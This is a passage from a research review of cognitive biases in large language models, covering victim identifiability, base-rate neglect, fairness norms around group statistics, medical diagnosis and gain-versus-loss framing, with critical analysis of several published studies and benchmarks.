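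Raiyan also told the models about the effect before they gave. One text said that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, and a second said that people react less strongly to statistics than to specific victims. A third called the tendency irrational and told the model to be consistent and put its money where it could do the most good. The *d* values were 0.35, 0.30 and 0.27 respectively, and they do not differ by more than chance. The third instruction raised gifts overall but did not close the gap, perhaps because each trial contains only one description. The model cannot compare its gift with what it would have given to the other recipient, and an instruction to do the most good may well favor the text that promises some good. The section on what makes the effects larger or smaller covers Raiyan's experiments with teaching models about the effect, putting both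 causes side by side, setting a warm-up task and asking for written reasoning.

### One child, eight children, three million

Kogut and Ritov concluded that identifying details help mainly when there is one victim. To test whether models follow this pattern, Raiyan described either one sick child or eight, with details ranging from none to a full account of each child. Without details, the models gave $3.33 to one child and $3.13 to eight. With full accounts, they gave $3.598 to one child and $3.594 to eight. Identifying the victims helped the group slightly more than the individual, the opposite of Kogut and Ritov's finding. The people in Majumder and colleagues' study were similarly indifferent to the number of children.

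A further experiment set the number of victims at 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000. The average gift was $3.29 for one victim and $2.38 for three million. Overall, the number of victims explained only about 6% of the variation in gifts, but this share ranged from 33% for LLaMA 3 70B to none for Granite and Qwen3 235B. Adding comparisons such as "enough to fill a large football stadium" raised gifts somewhat at the highest numbers but did not eliminate the decline.

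Raiyan interprets this as psychophysical numbing, the tendency for each additional victim to add less concern than the last. That would make gifts rise more and more slowly, but here they fell. The first step also removes the victim's name and age. The single victim is "a child named Amara, aged 6", while the ten or hundred children have neither names nor ages, so some of the 91-cent drop may come from losing those details.

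It is also unclear how a sensible donor should respond to the number of victims. Raiyan holds that a rational agent would give more as the number grows. But $5 buys the same amount of food whether ten children are hungry or three million, so a donor who cares about what the gift achieves has no obvious reason to give more in the larger crisis. Giving the same amount each time would be defensible. Giving less makes sense only for someone who cares what fraction of the problem the gift solves. Jenni and Loewenstein's studies supported this concern as the explanation for the effect in humans.

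Models do respond to numbers when the decision determines how many people live. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used dilemmas that state how many lives an action would save and how many it would sacrifice. In written versions, models including Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o-mini favoured the action more strongly as the number saved rose relative to the number sacrificed, but this effect nearly disappeared when the same dilemmas were presented as images. Each dilemma gave the models two numbers to compare, whereas the donation experiment gave each model only one.

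Models may respond almost equally to small and large quantities simply because they see them one at a time. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose sums between 20 pence and £12. They fitted curves in which the strength of the feeling is proportional to the sum raised to a power. A power of 1 means that doubling the sum doubles the rating. When nine models that had been through assistant training rated each sum in a separate prompt, the power was between 0.01 and 0.37, so doubling the sum raised the rating by at most 29%. When two of the models rated all the sums together, the power was between 0.87 and 0.98. The study tested sums of money rather than numbers of victims, but it suggests that a model can represent size well and still neglect it when judging a single case.

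Newer models may also handle size better. One of Alexander and Kling's tests compares cleaning up the household's local watershed with cleaning up a region about 25 times larger, which should be worth at least as much because it contains the watershed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued the region at less than the local watershed in five of the eight comparisons that could be scored, while the newer GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 passed every comparison. Nobody appears to have repeated Raiyan's donation experiments on models of that generation.

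### Self-rated distress

Some psychologists think the human effect occurs because a suffering individual distresses people and giving relieves that distress. In the experiment with one or eight sick children, Raiyan looked for the same pattern using five ratings of distress (such as "worried" and "upset") and five of empathy (such as "compassion").

The method, called mediation analysis, first estimates how much identifying the victims raises the distress rating. It then estimates how much more a model gives when that rating is a point higher and the degree of identification is the same. The product of the two estimates is the part of the effect that might come through distress. By this method, distress might account for 11 cents of the total effect of 41 cents and empathy for 2 cents, which leaves 28 cents that neither explains. The share for distress was larger when there was a single victim.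 Raiyan concludes that the models' generosity depends more on something like distress than on concern for the victim, as Kogut and Ritov had reported for people.

The arithmetic would come out the same if distress had no effect on the donation, because a story about a starving child could separately raise both the donation and the distress rating. A language model also writes its answer from beginning to end, and the layout puts the donation before the ratings, so the written ratings cannot have influenced the written donation. The donation could have influenced the ratings, because a model that has just given $5 can keep its answer coherent by reporting that it was upset. An internal state might still have shaped both, or a reasoning model might have settled on the ratings before it began its reply. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter would have to change the distress while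 keeping the facts about the victim the same.

Other evidence gives little reason to trust such ratings as a guide to behaviour. Marks and Vollberg also had their models choose between a sure sum and a gamble. A model's own ratings of how the outcomes would feel did not reliably predict its choices better than the sums did. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) examined wordiness, which is much easier to observe than distress. It compared models' ratings of their own wordiness with the number of words they wrote, and found a correlation of only .12, which could easily be chance.

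The ratings may only measure how upsetting the text is. A reader can judge that a story about a 28-pound child is distressing without feeling distressed, and a model trained on human writing can do the same.

### Victims as better people

Sympathy can also affect what a model believes about a victim. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge victims as more moral than otherwise identical people who have not been harmed. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models for this "virtuous victim" effect, using a story about Lucia, a student whose classmate Ariana borrows her iPad while they revise for an exam. Ariana returns the iPad in one version and breaks it in the other. The model then rates Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character on nine-point scales, and Liu combined these ratings into one score.

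All five models rated Lucia higher when her iPad was broken. The increase was 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1, 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.9 for ChatGPT 5 Instant, 1.4 for ChatGPT 5 Thinking and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The human benchmark is 0.5. Lucia has a name in both versions, so the increase must come from what happened to her and not from the reader being able to identify her.

Unlike the $5 gift, this judgment has a correct answer. The two scores should be the same, because Ariana's clumsiness is no evidence about Lucia's honesty. But the evidence for the effect is thin, because each score is an average of about ten answers and the result depends on a single story about minor damage. Liu's second story, about a sexual assault at a party, added little. ChatGPT 5 Instant gave the woman the maximum of 9 in every version, including the one in which nothing happened to her, and three of the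 five models produced no valid rating for at least one version.

When a model advises on policy, a person's trustworthiness matters more than their general virtue. Suppose the victim of a released defendant tells a legislature that such crimes are common. The victim knows a great deal about one crime but may know no more than anyone else about how common such crimes are. An assistant that trusts people more because they have suffered could end up with a wrong estimate of the rate, as well as being too generous to the victim. Liu did not test whether the higher ratings have this effect.

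## Whether models use base rates

Some probability questions have correct answers, unlike the question of how much to give Rokia, and a model that gives the base rate too little weight will get them wrong. How often a model makes this mistake depends on how much the question leaves out. Textbook problems state both the base rate and the reliability of the evidence, so the model only has to combine them. People who want advice rarely state either, so to answer them well, a model has to notice that it needs a base rate and then recall or look up a suitable one.

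### Problems that state every number

In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) gave fifteen models sixteen problems adapted from classic studies of human judgment. In one problem, someone attacks a person at night in a city where 15% of people are at least 185 cm tall. A witness says the attacker was at least that tall. In tests under similar conditions, the witness judged height correctly 80% of the time.

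The prior odds that the attacker was tall are 15 to 85. The witness is four times as likely to say "tall" about a tall person as about a short one, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives odds of 60 to 85, a probability of 41%.

GPT-3.5, from the family of models behind the first ChatGPT, solved this problem 2% of the time. By August 2024, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large got it right every time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 86% of the time. Fewer than 35% of people had solved it in earlier studies.

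The leading models also did fairly well on problems with two base rates. When the attack took place in a neighbourhood where 20% of people were tall, and there was no witness, they used the neighbourhood's figure instead of the city's in 94% of answers. They did less well (75%) when half the population was tall but only 15% of such attackers were.

Their worst result, 39%, may be due to a mistake in the answer key. In that problem, a second witness, who is right 70% of the time, says the attacker was short. Li and Rui list 41% as the correct answer, the same as with one witness. But if the witnesses err independently, the second report multiplies the odds by 30/70 and lowers the probability to about 23%, so a model that worked this out would have been marked wrong.

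### Beliefs and preferences

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues asked whether such progress extends to other kinds of judgment. They put sixteen questions from the psychology of bias to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, 100 times each. Ten questions were about beliefs and six were about preferences, such as whether to take a gamble.

Newer and larger models answered questions about beliefs more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten of these questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. But newer and larger models were also more human-like in their answers to the six questions about preferences. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of them, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Across the model families, moving from an older model to a newer one raised the share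 of rational answers by about 41 percentage points on beliefs and lowered it by about 22 points on preferences.

This contrast involves two different standards. An incorrect probability is a mistake whatever the person wants, but a preference counts as irrational here if it violates expected utility theory, and some of those violations are easier to defend. One example is the common human aversion to bets with unknown odds, which all four leading models also showed. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power improve their statistical reasoning, but they did not test either explanation.

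The base-rate question gave Jack's description and said that 30 of the 100 people were engineers. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave answers classed as rational in all 100 trials. Claude 3 Opus never did, although only 10% of its answers matched the typical human error. These scores are weak evidence of how much the base rate affected each model's answers, because nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for Jack's hobbies and the question always used the same number of engineers. The problem is also so famous that a model could have learned the expected answer from its training text.

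A forecasting task in the same study was harder to answer from memory. Models received a graph of 40 values from a random series and predicted later ones. The best forecast usually lies between the latest value and the long-run average, which is a kind of base rate. The largest models weighted the two roughly correctly when predicting one step ahead but, like people, gave the latest value too much weight when predicting five steps ahead.

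### Leaving out the strength of the evidence

Li and Rui's second experiment gives the base rate but not the likelihood ratio. Psychologists have supposedly written descriptions of 100 successful professors, and the model reads one chosen at random, about a man called Jason. In one version, 75 of the professors are computer scientists and 25 work in the humanities. In the other, the numbers are reversed. As in the lawyer-engineer problem, dividing the odds in one version by the odds in the other cancels the likelihood ratio, so the odds that Jason is a computer scientist should be nine times as high in the first version as in the second.

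When the description was bland (Jason is 30, able, motivated and popular with colleagues), four of the six models did almost exactly this. They answered about 75% in one version and 25% in the other, so they could use the base rates.

In another description, which resembled a stereotype, Jason is careful and conservative, enjoys coding and mathematical puzzles, and dislikes drawing and writing. The table shows the answers and the weight *a* on the base rate, calculated as in the first section (1 means following Bayes' rule and 0 means ignoring the base rate completely).

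| | Answer with 75 computer scientists | Answer with 25 | Ratio of odds (should be 9) | Weight *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 79% | 1.18 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 74% | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88% | 83% | 1.52 | 0.19 |
| Mistral Large | 84% | 77% | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 76% | 65% | 1.68 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89% | 76% | 2.58 | 0.43 |

Li and Rui combined results from older lawyer-engineer studies, which imply that people give the base rate a weight of about 0.42. Five of the six models gave it less weight than that. When the description suggested the humanities, all six did, and Mistral Large gave the same answer whichever group was larger.

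GPT-4o's two answers imply that it treated the coding description as multiplying the odds by about 3.2. If it had applied that multiplier to the full base rates, it would have answered 91% and 51%. It was able to do this sort of calculation. When Li and Rui asked it to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it, its answers became 95% and 67%, and the ratio between their odds rose to about 10. The new wording may have made the question look more like a probability exercise.

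GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B scored perfectly on the question about Jack, but their weights here range from 0.08 to 0.43. A high score on one famous problem is evidently a poor predictor of how a model treats a new description.

### Leaving out the base rate as well

Suppose someone asks about the attack but mentions only the witness, who is right 80% of the time. The question doesn't show that a figure is missing, so 80% looks like the answer. That would be right only if half of the possible attackers were tall. If 15% are tall, the answer is 41%, as before, and if 5% are tall, it is 17%. A good adviser would estimate the share of tall people or ask for it.

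Li and Rui did not test this shortened version, but their third experiment poses the same difficulty. The model is given a description of Adam, a quiet graduate student who is curious about plants, loves animals and enjoys puzzles. It then estimates the probability that he studies agricultural and veterinary science. The prompt omits how many students are in that field and how common Adam's traits are among them.

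When asked separately, GPT-4o estimated that 2% of American graduate students were in the field. It put the probability of Adam's description at 81% for a student in the field and 75% for one outside it, a likelihood ratio of only 1.08. These estimates imply a probability of about 2% that Adam was in the field, but GPT-4o answered 44%. It rated his resemblance to a typical student in the field at 0.87 out of 1.

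Those likelihoods are not credible, because far fewer than 75% of other students would fit the whole description. The models probably rated how plausible the description sounded. Adam's love of animals and plants must be some evidence that he studies veterinary science. If his description were five times as common among veterinary students as among other students, the right answer would be about 9%. For 44% to be right, it would have to be nearly 40 times as common.

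Across five models, the estimates for Adam were higher for fields whose students he resembled more and lower for fields that were more common. The lower estimates for common fields are partly a product of the design, since there were only three fields and Li and Rui wrote Adam's description to fit the rarest. The gap between 2% and 44% is better evidence of base-rate neglect.

The problem was hard to fix with instructions. Li and Rui tried four prompts that put increasing emphasis on Bayes' rule, and only the last got GPT-4o to work through the rule step by step. Even then, it used a base rate of 10% to 30%, although it had given 2% to 4% when asked for the base rate alone. The description seems to have affected the figure it recalled, so the calculation relied on an unreliable base rate.

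Li and Rui suspect that training on human preferences is responsible. This training typically shows a model one preferred and one rejected answer at a time, which rewards attention to what distinguishes the two but gives the model no information about how common each kind is. Worked mathematics in the training data would explain why the same models solve complete problems. But Li and Rui tested only instruction-tuned models, so they could not tell whether pretrained-only models do better.

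The models' knowledge of stereotypes, by contrast, is good. In *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*, Beucler, Purcell and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 rate how well adjectives such as "kind" describe groups such as nurses. GPT-4's ratings predicted average human opinion about as well as the pooled ratings of four or five people. Beucler and colleagues wanted a way to measure and vary how strongly the description in a base-rate problem suggests a group. Their example is a version of the lawyer-engineer problem with 996 lawyers and 4 engineers, in which Jack's hobbies would have to be more than 249 times as common among engineers as among lawyers to make him more likely an engineer.

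### What benchmarks count as bias

Large benchmarks cover many more models but provide less evidence about base rates. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases, using 220 scenarios written with psychologists. It scored each model's resistance to a bias as the share of its answers that were not biased. Scores for representativeness, the habit of judging probability by resemblance, ranged from 0.275 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.719 for o4-mini. GPT-4.1 scored 0.527 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.546.

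A typical question describes two people, an electrician and a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears dress trousers and a shirt. Knipper and colleagues regard the two as equally likely to be the therapist, so they count a model's answer as biased if it picks the person in dress trousers.

Before considering their clothes, each person is equally likely to be the therapist. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence. With prior odds of 1 to 1, Bayes' rule makes the posterior odds equal to the likelihood ratio, and the person in the shirt is the better guess for the therapist. The question therefore penalises a model for using relevant evidence and doesn't test whether it neglects a base rate. A model that claimed to be certain would deserve criticism, but the score doesn't distinguish such a claim from a reasonable guess.

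The scoring also counts irrelevant answers as resistance, since only biased answers lower the score. This may help explain why Falcon3-3B, a very small model, scored higher on representativeness (0.530) than Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.406).

The same benchmark's questions about availability, the habit of judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind, are more relevant to vivid anecdotes. In one, the user has just heard about a plane crash and wonders whether to fly. Gemma 2 9B replied that such stories are anecdotal and that flying is very safe. Most of the larger models scored above 0.9 on these questions, and o4-mini scored 0.982. However, the safety of flying is a standard example in discussions of this bias, so a model can recall that base rate more easily than one people read about less often, such as the reoffending rate of released defendants.

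*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same question with and without something that might trigger a bias. On questions of judgment, the average shift was between 2.7 and 7.7 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. These averages combine base rates with anchoring, sunk costs and a preference for the status quo, so they could be small even if one of these had a large effect.

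### Using group statistics and condemning them

Sometimes a model has learned a base rate but generates objections to its use. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on questions about gender and occupation. It followed a human study by Cao and colleagues (2019), in which people used group statistics themselves but thought badly of someone else who did.

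In the main experiment, a man and a woman work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. GPT-4o and Claude both rated the man as more likely to be the pilot. When told that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control, they revised their estimates in the direction Bayes' rule requires. After some unrelated questions, the next scenario described a different man and woman, who had both performed surgery. In it, "Person X" says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, with 4 as neutral. The median ratings were 3 to 4 for people, 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude.

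Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the two judgments are consistent if only doctors perform surgery. In at least 99% of trials in a separate experiment, the models had given 0% as the share of nurses who perform surgery. Given that figure, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, whatever the proportion of women in medicine, so Person X is wrong and "equally likely" is the Bayesian answer. Both models gave that answer every time in a preliminary study.

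The objection is weaker for other occupations, where the evidence is less conclusive. Suppose that one man in 1,000 and one woman in 5,000 is a butcher, and that carving up a pig is 100 times as common among butchers as among other people (all invented figures). A man who has carved up a pig then has a 9% chance of being a butcher and a woman has a 2% chance, so Person X would be right by a wide margin.

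Another preliminary study used three such occupations. The table shows the share of answers that agreed with the statistical judgment, followed by the average rating of Person X for making that judgment.

| What the man and woman both did | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carved up a pig (butcher) | 0%; 1.06 | 4%; 2.85 | 36%; 3.48 |
| Poured concrete (construction worker) | 1%; 1.54 | 44%; 3.58 | 42%; 3.82 |
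| Put out a fire (firefighter) | 61%; 2.39 | 0%; 2.50 | 40%; 3.54 |

Claude's answers about firefighters are the clearest case of inconsistency, because it criticised Person X for a judgment it had just made itself. In 61% of trials, it agreed that the man was more likely to be a firefighter. Its average rating of Person X in those trials would have been about 3.3, still below neutral, even if it had given the lowest possible rating in all the others.

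The differences between occupations are also hard to justify. Claude was most likely to use gender for firefighters, the only occupation for which GPT-4o never used it. Most workers in all three occupations are men, and neither statistics nor a general principle of fairness explains why a model would treat them so differently.

### When ignoring a group statistic is a choice

A model may still have good reason to avoid judging individuals by group statistics. Suppose most of the women on a hospital ward are nurses, and a receptionist assumes that every woman there is one. The receptionist is usually right, but the mistakes all fall on female doctors, who have to correct the assumption repeatedly. A society can reasonably decide to spare people that burden, even if doing so makes some judgments less accurate. Group statistics may also reflect earlier unfairness. For example, an arrest rate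 partly reflects where the police have looked.

Some benchmarks build in this norm. Huang and colleagues used questions about social groups that describe an ambiguous situation, with "Cannot be determined" as the correct answer. The three models chose it in 83% to 91% of cases. A model trained to answer this way might well give the same reply about Adam or the therapist, and a benchmark for base-rate neglect could score that reply as either a success or a failure.

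Companies may have deliberately trained models to follow the norm. Vitali and Banaji predicted that Claude would judge Person X more harshly because Anthropic trains it on an explicit set of values, and it did. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that this training was the cause.

The norm concerns how to treat people and what to say about them, and does not change any probability. A model could estimate that a man is more likely to be the pilot and still advise an airline to greet both employees the same way. The norm also applies to only some base rates. It doesn't cover the rarity of a disease, because using that rate wrongs nobody. In a bail case, a model can leave out the defendant's race and still take account of how rarely released defendants in general commit violence.

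The models in Li and Rui's study used racial statistics when a problem supplied them. One version of the witness problem replaced height with race and kept the same numbers. Four of the five leading models gave the correct answer of 41% every time. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced no usable result because it either declined to give a definite answer or did not follow the format.

### Rare diseases and forecasts

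In medicine, the base rate is the prevalence of a disease among patients like the one being examined. Doctors who neglect it overestimate the chance that a patient who tests positive has the disease, as in Gigerenzer's HIV example. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reports that many surgeons' answers neglected the base rate to some degree.

Language models learn which diseases are common from text, but how often people write about a disease is an imperfect guide to how many have it. Pu and Agrawal (2025), in *Counting Clues*, built a simple program that ranks diagnoses by how often each appears alongside the patient's symptoms in a large collection of training text. On one set of diagnosis questions it scored 52.7%, against 54.9% for OLMo Instruct 7B, a small language model. The similar scores suggest that word counts alone could produce most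 of the model's accuracy, though they don't prove that it works in the same way. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* warns against confusing the probability a model assigns to a disease's name as the next word with the probability that the patient has the disease.

A newer model, GPT-5.4, had trouble diagnosing rare diseases, which is a different problem from base-rate neglect. *MoBayes* (2026) compares it on 49 diseases with a system that uses a language model for conversation and a separate program for Bayesian calculation. GPT-5.4 on its own did much worse on the 16 rarest diseases than on common ones, and declined to make a diagnosis more often when the disease was rare. The combined system did about equally well on both. The paper attributes GPT-5.4's difficulty to its training text, in which common diseases appear more often.

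Favouring common diseases can be correct. Suppose one disease is 100 times as common as another, but a patient's symptoms are five times as typical of the rare one. The odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the common disease. A doctor who always diagnoses the common disease will be right for about 95% of patients with those symptoms but will miss every case of the rare one. In a test with equal numbers of both diseases, the same policy would fail badly, because the odds would be 5 to 1 in favour of the rare disease. GPT-5.4's poor results could therefore come from a sensible use of prevalence, a distorted idea of it, or both. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to compare its errors with those of a Bayesian doctor who knew the true prevalence. The rare disease may also be more dangerous, in which case it is worth testing for even at odds of 20 to 1 against.

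*ProbMedTOD* (2026), another diagnostic system, has the model estimate how many adults in a million currently have each disease before it considers any patient. The prompt includes an instruction not to answer zero just because a disease is rare. The model then estimates how often each disease produces each symptom. The patient's story therefore can't influence the base rate, whereas Adam's description appeared to inflate the one GPT-4o recalled. The estimate may still be wrong, but a doctor can check it against published figures.

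The forecasting instructions in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) and *AlphaBet* (2026) tell a model to begin with the base rate for similar events, so that a "vivid but unrepresentative story" does not dominate the forecast. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) also tried prompts that begin with base rates. Such instructions remind the model to use a base rate, but it still has to choose which past events count as similar, and a striking story can influence that choice too.

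## The same risk worded as a gain or a loss

Suppose an assistant advises one user to keep a release programme because 80% of defendants turn up for trial, and advises another to scrap it because 20% do not (the figures are invented). Both figures state the same fact, so the advice is inconsistent whether or not the programme is worth keeping. In the experiments on Rokia, different responses were not necessarily inconsistent, because her story and the famine figures contained different information.

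Doctors can also describe the risk of an operation as a chance of survival or a chance of death. According to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier asked GPT-4 about surgery for lung cancer. It recommended the operation in 75% of answers when the case gave survival figures and in 12% when it gave the equivalent mortality figures. This gap of 63 percentage points is larger than the 34-point gap found among physicians in earlier research. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no such effect. Both models date from 2023, and three studies from 2026 tested newer ones.

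### When two wordings are equivalent

These tests rely on description invariance, the principle that a choice should not depend on which of two logically equivalent descriptions a person reads. Tversky and Kahneman considered it essential to any theory of how people ought to choose. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* disputes that it is a general norm of rational behaviour. One reason to doubt it is that a speaker's choice of words can convey information. A surgeon who mentions the 90% who survive may be recommending the operation, and a patient who then agrees more readily may have understood the surgeon correctly.

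Two descriptions can also differ in meaning because each leaves something out. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* describes a theory based on this omission. In the gain version, only the gamble mentions that people might not be saved, which makes it look worse. In the loss version, only the gamble mentions that everyone might live, which makes it look better. Adding the missing information has strengthened, removed or reversed the effect in different experiments with people. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* reports that the effect can survive a full description.

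### Advice that changes with the wording

For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. The user asks what to do, and the model answers "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rates the risk from 1 to 5. The researchers tested each scenario at four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and gave a model only one version at a time.

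Seven models produced 6,644 complete sets of answers. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 sets (32.4%). A model changed between "yes" and "no" in only 42 sets (0.63% of the total), and the other changes were to or from "uncertain".

| Model | Recommendation changed | Switched between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% |
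| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% |

When loss wording changed the models' answers, it mostly moved them toward "no". In 1,301 sets, "uncertain" under gain wording became "no" under loss wording, and in 681, "yes" became "uncertain", which together make up 92% of all changes. Loss wording also raised the models' risk ratings, by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% but only 0.11 points when it was 80%. Three people rated a sample of the answers without knowing which wording had produced them. They also thought the answers to loss versions presented more risk and gave firmer guidance.

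Some of this could be chance, because a model may answer differently when asked the same thing twice. To check, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and put each version to three of the models three times. Answers to the same wording disagreed 7% of the time and answers to different wordings 34% of the time, so chance explains only a small part of the effect. (The rate fell to 6.7% when both versions stated both probabilities in the same sentence.)

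The three models in this smaller test differed widely. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 56.5% of comparisons between wordings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14.1%. Gemini's rate was less than half its rate in the main experiment. It is unclear how far Gemini exceeded its own chance variation, because the 7% for repeated questions is an average over all three models. GPT-5 was not in this test.

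### A sure result or a gamble

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used choices closer to the disease problem. Its four scenarios involve 600 people in an outbreak, a reserve fund of $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment in a storm and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the gamble saves everything or nothing. In the outbreak and the storm, the gamble has a one in three chance of success, so both options save a third on average. In the other two scenarios, the chance is somewhere between 10% and 50%.

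Six models answered without extended reasoning. In some runs, a model could first read two, three or four of seven information cards about the options, with titles such as "Cost", "Timing" and "Worst case". The table gives the share of safe choices without cards, followed by the gap between gain and loss wording in percentage points, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Safe choices without cards (gain / loss) | Gap, no cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
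|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

With no cards, every model took the safe option much more often under gain wording than under loss wording, as people do. With cards, this gap was smaller than the same model's gap without them in 17 of 18 comparisons.

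Reading more could have narrowed the gap between gain and loss wording without making the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the added facts favoured the safe option. The gamble took effect later, had more side effects and harmed more people if it failed. When models could open three or four cards, at least 90% of runs included "Worst case". Under gain wording, four of the six models already chose the safe option almost every time without cards, and the other two did so more than 80% of the time. The added facts could therefore raise the share of safe choices much more under loss wording.

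Two other features of the design could have produced the same result. The cards describe outcomes both as saved and as lost, so a model that opened the right two cards saw both wordings. A model with cards also answered over two turns instead of one, which might have affected its choice. None of this explains why GPT-4o-mini's gap grew from 36 to 66 points as it read more, although the cards still favoured the safe option.

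For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario worded as 400 certain deaths. They chose the safe option there in 73% and 66% of runs with cards, respectively, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. These models may have learned the usual human answer from the many published accounts of the disease problem. They may also have reacted to the explicit mention of deaths, which the gain version does not contain.

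Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the scenarios to 198 students. When they had read at most one card, the students chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. They saw the outbreak and fund scenarios only as gains, and always before the other two, so topic and order could explain some of this difference.

### Real losses instead of reworded gains

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans three pairs of options. One pair was an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500, with the sums presented as winnings in the gain version and as losses in the loss version. The benchmark was a chooser who always takes the better average payoff. The gamble averages 4,000, so this chooser takes it when the sums are winnings and takes the certain 3,500 when they are losses.

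Ge and colleagues report that reasoning models were insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models were highly sensitive to it. The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) correlated with the benchmark at 0.86 to 1, compared with below 0.5 for the conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, and 0.14 for people.

However, winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different events, not two descriptions of one event. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* uses the term "reflection effect" for a change of preference between real gains and real losses. To make the outcomes match, an experimenter has to give participants in the loss condition money at the start. Someone who receives $6 and then loses $4 ends up with the same $2 as someone who wins $2. Ge and colleagues' options included no such starting sum. *Framing Matters* (2026)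 makes a related complaint that research on language models often confuses framing with persuasion or with changes to the facts.

The formula for consistency shows how much this matters. If *p*(gain) is the share of answers that choose the gamble when winning and *p*(loss) is the share that choose the same gamble when losing, then for one pair:

consistency = 1 − |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|

A chooser gets the full score of 1 by switching options between the two versions. The benchmark chooser does so by gambling to win and accepting the certain loss. Someone who follows the classic human pattern, taking the certain win and gambling to avoid the loss, also scores 1. A cautious person who takes the certain option both times scores 0, despite having a stable attitude to risk. This may be why people appeared less affected by framing than the conversational models did, a result that surprised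 Ge and colleagues.

In the experiment, the leading reasoning models generally chose the option with the better average payoff, for losses as well as gains. The averages in one pair were 33 and 32.64, so a model that nearly always chooses the better average is almost certainly calculating.

To find out where this ability comes from, Ge and colleagues compared conversational versions of three open models with versions trained for mathematical reasoning. In all three pairs, the reasoning version was closer to the benchmark. They also estimated each model's decisiveness, or how reliably it picks the option it values more, on a scale from 0.01 (almost random) to 1,000 (almost certain). For losses, the estimates for the conversational and reasoning versions were 0.01 and 403 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.01 and 1,000 for Qwen3-30B, and 121 and 1,000 for Olmo-3-7B.

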